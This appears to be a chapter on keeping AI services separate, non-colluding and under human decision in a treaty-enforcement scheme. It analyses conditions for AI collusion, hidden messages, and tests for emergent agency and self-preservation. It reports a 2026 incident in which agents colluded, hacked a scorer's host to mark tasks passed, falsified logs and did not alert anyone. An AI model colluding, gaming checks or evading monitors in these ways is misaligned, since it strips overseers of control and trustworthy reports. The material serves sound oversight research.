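Recent experiments let us check some of these claims about efficiency. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organization. In one kind, the agents worked independently and a program only joined their answers together. The other three had a central coordinator, discussion among equals, or both. Every team had the same computing budget as the single agent.

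Teams did much better than single agents at financial analysis, where a central coordinator could have several agents research news and company filings at the same time. The average score rose from 0.349 for a single agent to 0.631, an 80.8% improvement. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Central coordination cut the score by 50.3%, and independent work cut it by 70.0%. In one case, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object, while a team assigned separate agents to unnecessary research and checks.

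A central coordinator also contained errors better, because it could check the work before passing it on. Kim and colleagues estimate that coordination mistakes multiplied by 17.2 in independent teams and by 4.4 in centralized ones. These figures describe extra work in the agents' records rather than failed tasks. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

The coordinator that catches errors also receives every service's results and directs what each one does, so it is the part most likely to become Ngo's overseer. A designer could reduce this risk by separating checking from planning. In the training-limit example, ordinary software could reject a list of suspect sites if evidence is missing, without deciding what the investigation service does next.

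*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer one agent. An agent's summary of what it knows can't contain more information about the right answer than the agent had, so an ideal single agent is at least as good as a team that passes summaries around. In tests on questions that required several linked facts, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best, except when the thinking budget was too small for useful reasoning. The paper also predicts that teams can catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long or confusing text.

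*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this exception. A single agent makes more mistakes as its record of earlier work grows, while a team loses something each time one agent hands a summary to the next. The paper gives illustrative numbers for checking a list of transactions, where the team uses a fresh agent for every five. With those numbers, the team would get a list of ten completely right about 85% of the time, against 84% for a single agent. For a list of 100, the team would succeed about 16% of the time and the single agent about once in 50,000 attempts. In a test with one model, Anchan and Sen predicted that splitting the work would help beyond about ten steps, and the team did better than the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps.

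Giving one agent all the information doesn't always help. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), a central agent with everybody's observations usually did better than separate agents that had to talk to each other, but two models did worse at dividing up tasks when centralized. In *ROAR* (2026), which tested teams in action games, central control helped when the game waited for each move. It helped much less when agents had 250 milliseconds, and little or not at all when they had 40.

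Teams can also coordinate well without a central coordinator. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents trained to coordinate through bids earned an average reward of 41.5 in a crafting game, compared with 25.4 for the best alternative. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to avoid an overseer, but services that learn to fit together in this way may become one agent without a central part for inspectors to find. Adding more agents can also be inefficient. In the software projects of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), computation per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

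None of these experiments measured whether a team had acquired goals of its own. They show that the pressure to merge for efficiency varies with the task. Chip records, satellite images and electricity readings are easy to divide, so the registry and detection services can probably stay separate with little loss of efficiency. Planning a response to a determined state is more like the Minecraft task, because each step depends on how the opponent reacted to the previous one. So the pressure is strongest in the service where Soares expected to find dangerous general intelligence. It may also grow, because Kim and colleagues found that using a team tended to hurt performance on tasks that a single agent already solved more than 45% of the time, and single models have improved a lot since 2025.

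### Patchwork general intelligence

Services could become generally capable as a group without anyone merging them, as in Drexler's model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls such a network of agents a *patchwork AGI*. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trend, and a fourth assemble the report. Businesses would have good reason to build such networks, since the best general model is expensive and cheap specialists are often good enough.

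Tomašev and colleagues worry most about unplanned networks, because one could become generally intelligent without anyone recognizing it. This could happen gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduced a better way of assigning tasks. A network that included people would still count as generally intelligent, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs. In the training-limit example, inspectors would be close to the position of those hired people if the services chose every site they visited.

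A group can be generally capable without acting as one agent, just as a city can build bridges, cure diseases and write operas without having a single goal. But specialists need to coordinate, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that group agency may easily emerge from this need. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for two signs of a patchwork AGI: groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can, and lasting clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. The treaty's services would show the first sign from the start, since none of them can enforce the limit alone. The inspectors should therefore pay more attention to new clusters, especially ones that nobody designed.

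### Four tests for unified agency

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that an organized group can be an agent. They list seven capacities that make up agency, including planning, learning and the ability to work without outside control, and a system can have each to a different degree. An inspectorate should therefore expect its tests to give mixed results that change over time, and it should repeat them whenever developers retrain a service.

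**Does the system work around a missing part?** The inspectors could switch off the detection service for a week without warning. If the list of suspect sites stops arriving and the duty inspector gets an error message, the services are probably separate. It would be more alarming if the investigation service began searching satellite images or the response planner found another source of electricity data. Engineers often build backups into important systems, so the designer should write down in advance which service may replace which, and only an unlisted replacement counts as evidence of a common goal.

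One sign that the joined services act as one agent is that they make the same trade-offs everywhere. Suppose the detection service normally lists 100 sites a month, and the investigation service recommends visits to 12 of them. If officials secretly remove 40 sites at random before passing on the list, the number of recommended visits should fall to about seven. If it stays near 12 month after month because the investigation service has begun to accept weaker evidence, the system is keeping to a target that nobody gave it. This is a small version of the test in which Jørgensen and colleagues changed some citizens' preferences and checked whether a single-agent model predicted the result. A consistent trade-off is harmless if it comes from a published rule of the council, such as a limit on false accusations per violation caught.

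**Does the system protect its own continuation?** Officials could tell the services, in a random half of the case files, that the inspectorate will close next month unless it finds more violations. If the reports on those cases are more alarming than the others, or if services leave work running past their deadlines, something in the system is acting to keep it going. The services might recognize the test and behave unusually well. A real budget dispute would be more informative, but the inspectors would then have their own jobs to protect. If they also start to favour alarming reports, the people and the services may be protecting the system together.

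**Do knowledge and planning come together in one place?** Auditors need to examine what the system does with information, because eight services that run on the same model look identical internally. They would record which process reads the others' results, keeps a memory between cases, and gives instructions to the rest. In the original design, no process does all three. The response planner comes closest, since it has broad knowledge and makes plans, but it can't contact anyone. An overseer that assigned work to all the other services would fail the test from the start, even if it behaved well.

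The trial in which services learned to seek more findings shows why one test isn't enough. The system would pass the last test, because no single service directs the others, and it might pass the first if every part still depended on the rest. But it would probably fail the test of trade-offs, because all the services have come to favour findings over accuracy. Services that deliberately worked together to deceive the inspectors could manipulate any of these results, so the inspectors would need other safeguards.

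The inspectors can run the same kind of experiment on the people in charge. An inspector who examined only the three critics in the vote on plans A, B and C would find no common goal. If a different official set the order of votes for a few months and the system began to choose milder plans, the inspector would know that the preference for harsh plans had come from the previous official.

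## Keeping services from colluding or failing together

Suppose the response planner writes a plan with a late, harmless-looking step that would give one member state control of everyone else's chip supply, and five critics review the plan and approve it. They may have detected the step but not reported it so that the plan would go ahead. That would be *collusion*, cooperation among AI systems that defeats the checks people set them up to provide on one another. Or all five may have missed the step because they have the same blind spot, which would be a shared error. Collusion goes further than the drift towards more findings in the trial, because no service there hid anything.

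The council sees five approvals whether the critics collude or all miss the same step, but the two problems need different remedies. Preventing the critics from contacting one another or the planner makes collusion harder, but they will miss the same step just as often.

### Drexler's conditions for collusion

In section 20 of his 2019 report, which he later reissued as *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler lists six conditions that affect how easily AI systems can collude. He assumes that any of the systems might be untrustworthy and asks how to arrange them so that even selfish systems would lose by colluding to deceive people.

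| Condition | Easier to collude | Harder to collude | Engineering reason to choose the harder side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Competing proposals give better answers |
| Sensitivity to defectors | A plot works even if some refuse | A plot fails if anyone refuses | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| Diversity | Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have opposed jobs |
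| Communication | Any system can contact any other | A few limited channels | Fewer links mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions that others can hardly observe | A fixed model that forgets past tasks gives stable results |
| Common knowledge | All know the conditions above | Systems lack knowledge of their circumstances | Developers train each system on what its task requires |

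The last column contains Drexler's main argument, that designers don't have to give up much to prevent collusion because they would want most of these features anyway. This still seems right for communication and repetition. It has become much less convincing for diversity and common knowledge, now that one general model with broad knowledge can fill all eight roles.

The number of systems matters less than how many of them must join a plot for it to succeed. Suppose each critic has an 80% chance of joining, independently of the others. If a single objection stops a plan, a plot among ten critics succeeds with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, and a plot among twenty succeeds about 1% of the time. But if a majority decides, a plot needs only six of the ten critics and succeeds about 97% of the time. With twenty critics, this rises to 99.7%. Adding critics therefore helps only if a few objections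 are enough to stop a plan. One reader objected to Drexler that dictators keep their inner circles small because a large circle makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough allies. This resembles the majority case, since a coup can succeed without everyone's support.

### The 2022 debate

Drexler published the argument again in 2022 and complained that he still hadn't seen an explicit case for robust collusion, seven years after the AI researcher Paul Christiano had discussed the question. Yudkowsky replied that if twenty entities much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating with one another, it is arrogant to think people can prevent it. Each could model the minds the others might have, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. He argued that people couldn't join such a deal because they can't predict the AIs well enough, and that anyone who could predict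 them that well might as well negotiate with a single AI.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* develops this view. Very good reasoners might reason so similarly that each could predict the others without any contact. They could also promise to build a successor that pursues a weighted sum of their goals, rather like Harsanyi's group, or hide messages in ordinary text. The essay's simplest argument is that AIs would negotiate with each other more often than with humans. Two colonial powers may hate each other far more than they hate a local tribe, but because they negotiate with each other much more often, each can improve on any offer the tribe makes. This is a good reason to take Drexler's limits on communication seriously. The limits wouldn't help against AIs that can coordinate without contact, but that possibility is the most speculative part of the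 argument.

AIs with conflicting goals can still have reason to form such an alliance. Suppose two AIs each value controlling the world at 1 and every other outcome at 0. Each gets 0 if people switch both off, but expects 0.5 if the AIs defeat people together and toss a coin for the world, so they should cooperate. If each instead valued the other's victory at −1, the coin toss would also be worth 0, and they would have no reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train AIs to have exactly opposite goals.

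Drexler answered that people were dismissing a whole family of promising designs, and that doing so required something like a theorem, because an example of AIs that would collude doesn't show that all AIs would. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof, and he agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligences wouldn't cooperate. He wanted to know which sets people could build with present training methods before the world ended. He could believe that fairly weak AIs wouldn't cooperate, but he asked, as in Soares's dilemma, what those weak AIs could do about stronger ones six months later.

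Drexler is right that collusion isn't inevitable in every design, but as another reader pointed out, a council choosing one design needs to know more than that. This reader thought copies of one model were reasonably likely to collude and knew of no way to prevent it. Drexler suggested treating all copies as a single source of information. Designers could also deny the copies a shared clock so that they couldn't time their actions together. They could also rerun offline copies from a saved state to see how they behave under different circumstances. The audit service could run these tests on old cases from the response planner.

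Whether services collude depends largely on their goals. A critic that cares only about its current task gains nothing from a plot to control the world. But if it values a successful plot at 100 and the reward for exposing one at 1, it should join whenever it thinks the plot has more than a 1% chance, so making collusion merely unlikely to succeed wouldn't deter it. Drexler's conditions are therefore less reliable for the services Yudkowsky fears than for services whose goals are already limited.

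Yudkowsky also thought that building AIs to catch one another lying would make them more dangerous, because they would have to think about minds and deception. He preferred a single AI that thought only about one piece of engineering, with an alarm to warn people if it began thinking about minds. The chip registry can easily avoid that subject, but an auditor can't look for deception without thinking about minds.

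Davidad took a middle position. He was convinced that designers could make collusion very unlikely, but only with great care and a large ensemble. He agreed with Yudkowsky that in an unconstrained game between two AIs, such as a debate in front of a human judge, collusion probably becomes almost certain as the AIs become more intelligent. On this view, the council would be foolish to rely on one planner and one critic. Davidad also favoured jobs in which collusion achieves little, such as guiding a logic solver.

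### Five checkers with a common flaw

Honest checkers can fail together too. Suppose five checkers each miss 10% of faults, independently of one another. All five miss the same fault with a probability of 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that a fault falls into a blind spot common to all of them. The probability that all five miss it becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^5 ≈ 0.05,

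or about one in 20. This is 5,000 times as high as before, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot will never bring it below 5%.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a similar model, in which, with probability *ρ*, the agents are either all correct or all wrong, and otherwise they err independently. The correlation between any two agents' errors is also *ρ*. If each of five agents errs 10% of the time, all five err with probability 0.1*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) × 0.1^5, or about one in 20 when *ρ* is 0.5.

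Long before language models, engineers found that versions of the same program written by separate teams could fail together. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that challenged the earlier hope that such versions would fail at different times. Later theory explained these shared failures by showing that some inputs are difficult for everyone.

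Checkers can also share a mistake because they rely on the same information. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue with two supposedly independent checks that both used the same table of status codes. The checks could never disagree about what a code meant, so comparing them couldn't reveal errors in the table. Somebody found the errors only by going back to the source's own definitions.

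### How often models make the same mistakes

On some tasks, extra copies of one model add almost nothing. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers from the typical model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, while 30 from different models were worth only about 1.65.

These figures come from a standard formula. If *n* checkers' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

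*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent checkers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to AI judges that chose the better of two responses. Their main group consisted of five openly available models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5.

The more accurate judges were less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges, and they all erred at once 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had found the same tendency in over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same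 wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models shared many even when their companies and designs differed.

Similar training data may explain this, although neither experiment establishes the cause. Either way, buying from several suppliers may not be enough to meet Drexler's diversity condition. Mixing strong and weak models may work better. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models' errors and those of the open models. Adding five open judges to six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed group's majority vote was not always more accurate than the three leading judges from different companies. It was right less often on one set of questions (91.5% against 93.3%) and more often on another (71.3%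 against 68.0%).

Voting can discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer to 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Average correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave the same mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted 2.3%. The measured rate is very close to the 5% assumed for the five checkers, but it is based on only 17 problems, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Finding faults in a diplomatic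 plan is also very different from solving mathematics problems, so a designer would have to measure how often the actual critics fail together on plans with known faults.

Human checkers may add more independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. This is a good reason for the technical committee to keep some human forecasters when it sets the permitted size of training runs, although a lower correlation doesn't make them more accurate.

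### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, a large population of agents cooperated against the wishes of the people running them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 came to share a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and wanted to make the scorer mark those tasks as passed.

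Of the conditions Drexler lists as making collusion harder, only a large number of agents was clearly present, and it didn't prevent collusion. The attack didn't need every agent's cooperation. One agent recognized it as malicious and refused to take part, but the others carried on. A warning to a human might have stopped them, but no agent sent one. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six agents that had even considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone.

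There was little diversity among the agents involved. About 95% ran on one internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and shared a wish to pass the test, and they often understood messages too short for an outsider to follow. In practice they could communicate freely, whatever OpenAI had intended. They dealt with one another repeatedly for days and could see what others had tried, and the message board gave them a great deal of common knowledge.

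Some of this common knowledge was wrong. The agents believed that the scorer would read the records of their work to check for cheating, and they put enormous effort into deceiving it, but OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. Collusion and shared error can therefore occur together, with hundreds of agents cooperating based on the same mistake.

The incident also raises a problem that Drexler's list doesn't cover. He asks when collusion would be a losing strategy for selfish systems, but many of these agents risked failing their own tasks to help the rest, and they often wrote of helping their "peers" or the "collective". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* highlights an agent that continued the attack partly because of "peers doing it". Rewarding agents like these for exposing others might not work. Their behaviour may have come from training,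 since one OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

The incident is strong evidence that many similar agents can organize quickly, and that a plan to isolate them may fail. Such incidents may not be unusual. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports the discovery of another message board that OpenAI's agents had used, and predicts that more capable agents will increasingly find their own ways to communicate.

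The incident is much weaker evidence about an ensemble designed to resist collusion. Nobody had assigned any of the agents to criticize the others or given them opposed objectives. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI also hadn't used monitors of the agents' written reasoning in these tests, though the company said they would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. We can't tell from the incident whether a critic would have reported the others or joined them.

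An AI auditor can apparently be too sympathetic to agents like itself even without colluding with them. In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though some of the agents involved ran on the same model. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had given a malicious action an innocent description, and the reviewer failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the action. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they couldn't rule it out.

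### Choices for the training limit

The easiest improvement is to give every service a way to report a problem directly to a person outside the council, and to state in its instructions that reporting is part of its job. Some agents in July gave the lack of such a channel or instruction as a reason for saying nothing. The main drawback is the time people would spend reading false alarms. The incident is another reason to keep logs and monitors out of the services' reach, since at least 96 of the agents falsified small parts of their own records.

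The response planner and its critics should run on different base models. At the prices in the earlier example, training a second general model for the critics would cost another $1 billion, and two leading models might still make many of the same errors. The treaty members could save money by using a few weaker open models as additional critics. Each would miss more faults than a leading model, but they might catch some that the leading models all miss.

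It may be more useful to give the critics different evidence. One could work from chip records, another from satellite images, and a third from inspectors' notes. Each would have less evidence and so make more mistakes. Suppose this raised each critic's own miss rate from 10% to 20% but reduced the common blind spot from 5% to 1%. The probability that all five miss a fault would then be 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2^5, or about one in 97, which is about a fifth of the original five's. This works only if the evidence comes from separate sources, and a suspect who can falsify the chip records may be able to falsify the inspectors' notes as well.

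A single objection should pause any plan that is hard to reverse until people have looked into it. If each of five critics independently and wrongly objects to 5% of good plans, at least one will object to about 23% of them. The response planner runs about ten times a year, so the council would lose time over two or three good plans a year, which is acceptable. The same rule would not work for the workload classifier, which runs 2,400 checks a day, because inspectors would have to look into more than 500 false alarms daily. For routine checks, they need a majority vote or a simple comparison with the meters.

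Critics should judge a plan separately before seeing each other's opinions. They can send their full explanations to the council, while other services receive only a verdict in a fixed form. This leaves little room for hidden messages, but it also prevents critics from learning from each other's arguments. Officials would have to decide which arguments to pass on, which takes time and gives them some influence over the result.

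Finally, inspectors need to test the critics together by planting faults in old plans and counting how often every critic misses the same fault. If they plant 300 faults and at least one critic catches each, they can be about 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 faults, and nobody is going to write that many realistic ones. Even the smaller test covers only the kinds of fault its writers thought of, so inspectors should ask people outside the project to write some of them.

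## Keeping decisions with the human coordinators

Critics can warn the council that a plan is dangerous, but the council still has to read the warning, understand it and choose. Drexler's arrangement depends on this choice, which lets people use a planner whose judgment they don't trust. The choice could become worthless if the council had no time to think, or if everything it knew about the situation came from the services.

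### Tactical and strategic decisions

Drexler expects people to leave fast tactical decisions to machines and keep the strategic ones. In section 27 of his 2019 report, he argues that competition gives them little reason to hand over strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and success is often hard to define. A machine that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options, so leaders can get most of the benefit while still making the choice themselves. Drexler thinks handing over more and more authority would bring leaders growing risks and shrinking benefits, and he expects them to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

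This is a reasonable answer to Gwern's argument that competition removes people from the process, as long as the process is slow. If the council spends one day of a 90-day operation choosing a plan, removing it makes the operation about 1% faster, which is hardly worth the risk. But removing the council makes a four-hour response four times as fast if its decision takes three of those hours.

Most violations of a training limit develop over weeks, but some threats would develop faster. Suppose inspectors learn that somebody is copying a forbidden model out of a data centre and will finish in four hours. The response-planning service alone may take two days. Drexler would have people approve a response beforehand, which works quite well here. The council could authorize inspectors to cut a site's outside network connection whenever two separate sensors detect such a transfer. If that proves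 to be a mistake, they can reconnect the site the same evening.

It works badly if the data centre belongs to a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, and the only way to stop the copying is to attack that state's power grid. This decision is as urgent as missile defence and as serious as any strategic decision. Drexler thinks that events requiring a large, unplanned response at superhuman speed will be rare, especially if leaders have had excellent advice beforehand. If one occurs, a leader could scan a menu of "presumably excellent options" and make "a quick, gut choice". He is probably right that such events are rare, but a stabilizing intervention has to work in the rare cases too. A leader with ten minutes to choose can't check whether the options are excellent, so she is mostly trusting whoever wrote the menu.

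Drexler also distinguishes three ways for people to be involved in AI research. They can participate in the work (which may slow it down), guide it by setting objectives, or monitor it and step in when something looks wrong. Guidance and monitoring needn't cause any delay. But he makes this point only about basic research, which has no direct effect on the world. It would be a mistake to extend it to enforcement, because inspectors who only monitor an automatic power cut would discover an error after the power was already off.

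### Advice that isn't optimized for acceptance

Even with plenty of time, the council could be choosing among plans that a service has worded to get a particular answer. Drexler points out in section 25 that optimizing advice to produce results in the world also optimizes it to be accepted, because advice that nobody follows produces no results. A service optimized this way would tend to distort its estimates of costs and risks. He proposes instead optimizing the advice for the results it would have *if the client accepted it*.

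Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if the council adopts it and nothing otherwise. The council has a 40% chance of adopting it after an honest description, and a 90% chance after one that leaves out the risk of retaliation. A planner scored on actual results would average 4 points for the honest description and 9 for the misleading one. A planner scored on results assuming adoption would get 10 points for either, so it gains nothing by misleading the council.

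This removes a reason to deceive the council, but it doesn't supply a reason to be honest, since both descriptions get the same score. Developers would still have to reward accurate forecasts of costs and risks separately. Such a score is also hard to learn from experience, because only the plans the council adopts have results. If the council has mostly cut off power to small companies that were about to give in anyway, 18 of 20 power cuts might be recorded as successes. A planner trained on those records would badly overrate power cuts against a determined state, even if it had no wish to manipulate anybody.

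Drexler points out that competition can bring the problem back. If developers succeed when clients like their systems' output, the most appealing advice wins whether or not it is true, much as the most gripping news story does. The treaty members could accidentally recreate this problem if they bought the planner from a company and renewed the contract according to how often the council adopted its plans. The company would then have a reason to make the plans persuasive, regardless of the score its engineers had specified.

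He would rather have the service offer a set of options with different costs, benefits and risks, leaving out only those that are no better than another option in any respect and worse in at least one. This suits a council whose members want different things. But with several kinds of cost and risk, dozens of options could remain, and somebody has to cut them to the four the council has time to read. Whoever makes that cut has a good deal of influence over the result, like the official who could get any plan she wanted by arranging the order of votes.

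### 7,300 false alarms a year

People can lose control of routine decisions less noticeably, because there are so many of them. In the training-limit example, suppose 2,000 sites each send in one report a day, and 1% of reports from compliant sites raise a false alarm. The inspectorate would then face 2,000 × 365 × 0.01, or 7,300, false alarms a year, and perhaps one real violation. If an inspector needs six hours to clear each alarm, this would take 43,800 hours a year, or about 23 full-time staff who would almost never find a violation.

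A triage service that removes 99% of the false alarms would make the workload manageable, but it would also determine which cases the inspectors see. Only 73 false alarms would remain, and one inspector could investigate them in 438 hours, less than a quarter of a working year. People would still investigate and decide every case that reached them, but if the service wrongly discarded the real violation, no inspector would make a decision about it.

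The service can gain this authority without anyone granting it. In the first year, it might only sort the alarms, while 23 inspectors work through the whole pile and find nothing in the bottom 99%. That is very weak evidence, since there was only one violation to find, but it persuades the finance ministries to cut the staff to three in the second year. In the third, the developers release an update that removes 99.5% of false alarms instead of 99%, and the inspectors are pleased to have fewer cases. The treaty still gives every decision to people, but taking back the decisions they have lost would mean hiring and training 20 inspectors.

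After clearing the original 73 alarms, the three who remain would have time to check about 880 of the 7,227 discarded ones, chosen at random. This would give them a 12% chance of catching any given violation that the service had dropped. They would learn more by feeding the service realistic fake violations. If it forwarded all 59 of 59 fakes, they could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of violations like those. The fakes take work to write, and the results would be only weak evidence about methods of cheating that their writers didn't think of.

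Sometimes a simple rule can replace the service. A large training run lasts for weeks, so the inspectors could investigate a site only if it raised an alarm two days in a row. If false alarms were independent from day to day, this rule would also leave 73 cases a year (2,000 × 365 × 0.01²). Everyone on the council could understand the rule and vote to change it. In practice there would be more than 73 cases, because a faulty meter would raise the alarm every day. A violator who knew the rule could also evade it by training only on alternate days, but a 45-day run would then take about 90 days, which would give the inspectors more time to detect it by other methods.

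### Maven and the school in Minab

Military targeting in 2026 is an example of people approving the output of such a chain at high speed. The US armed forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data into a single picture for commanders. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February, Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps identify points of interest but doesn't directly create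 targets.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. On paper, Maven performed a series of bounded functions and left the final choice to people, like the detection, planning and enforcement-support services in the training-limit example, although Maven's builders integrated its functions much more closely.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including an elementary school in Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media said at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

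The reports agree that the basic mistake was an outdated entry in the main military database, which still listed the school as a military facility. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but walls and separate entrances had divided it from the base years before, and satellite images showed a soccer pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the database.

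Accounts differ on why nobody corrected the mistake before the strike. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The company has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which has reportedly caught some anomalies.

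CNN's sources described almost the opposite problem. They said the targeting system did carry warnings that some records were years out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway for "expediency". According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 CNN, a senior officer had to approve each flagged target before it could go on the list, so the system had the kind of human checkpoint a designer might add. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had been updating the most threatening and mobile targets first and had left fixed sites largely unverified.

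Others reject the emphasis on AI. Former military officials told Semafor that people had supplied the outdated data (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Crootof (2026) compares the strike with mistaken American attacks in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the school.

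These accounts can be reconciled. Some people may have taken the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data was sound, while others saw explicit warnings and overrode them. Psychologists call the first tendency *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's output, or lack of output, without checking. The second is a failure to defer to the machine when it was right. Both mistakes saved time. Telling officials to trust AI less would be too simple, because here they apparently should have given more weight to its warnings and less to the absence of warnings.

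By mid-October the Pentagon hadn't released its report, and Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited Bloomberg as saying it wouldn't be published until after 3 November at the earliest. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. There is also no public account of how much Maven's ranking contributed to the site becoming a first-day target, or of how long anyone looked at it. The missing civilian-harm review might not have caught the error.

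The case still weakens Drexler's argument in one respect. Senior people kept their authority, as he predicted, and no enemy forced them to approve targets in minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow that would paralyse Iran's forces, and this strategic decision determined how much time was left for tactical decisions. Ten minutes of human attention for each of 1,000 targets comes to 167 hours, or almost a week around the clock for one team. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, which made it possible to plan an attack too large for the remaining checks. A council could overload its own inspectors in the same way by ordering them to raid every suspect site in the world on the same morning.

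### Steiner's police state

A much larger intervention would put far more strain on the people approving decisions. Charlie Steiner argues that "CAIS is actually Orwellian" in a post from his series *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar* (Steiner, 2022). He grants that the future in Drexler's report sounds tame, with business carrying on much as usual. But he argues that it would stay that way only if nobody could upset it, which probably means taking away the freedom to build AI and to use the strongest systems without restrictions, and watching everyone closely enough to enforce this. The people who hold power today would get the AI first and would use it to keep things as they are. Steiner calls the result a totalitarian police state, though he prefers it to extinction.

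One reader asked why this was a problem for CAIS in particular, since any system that stops people from building rogue AI seems to have the same implication. Another thought that governments would need to control most AI-operated weapons, but could let people own very capable assistants that lacked the resources to do much damage. Both have a point. Reading the electricity meters of 2,000 data centres is far less intrusive than a police state. But as the permitted size falls, enforcement moves towards smaller and more private computers, which is the direction Steiner fears.

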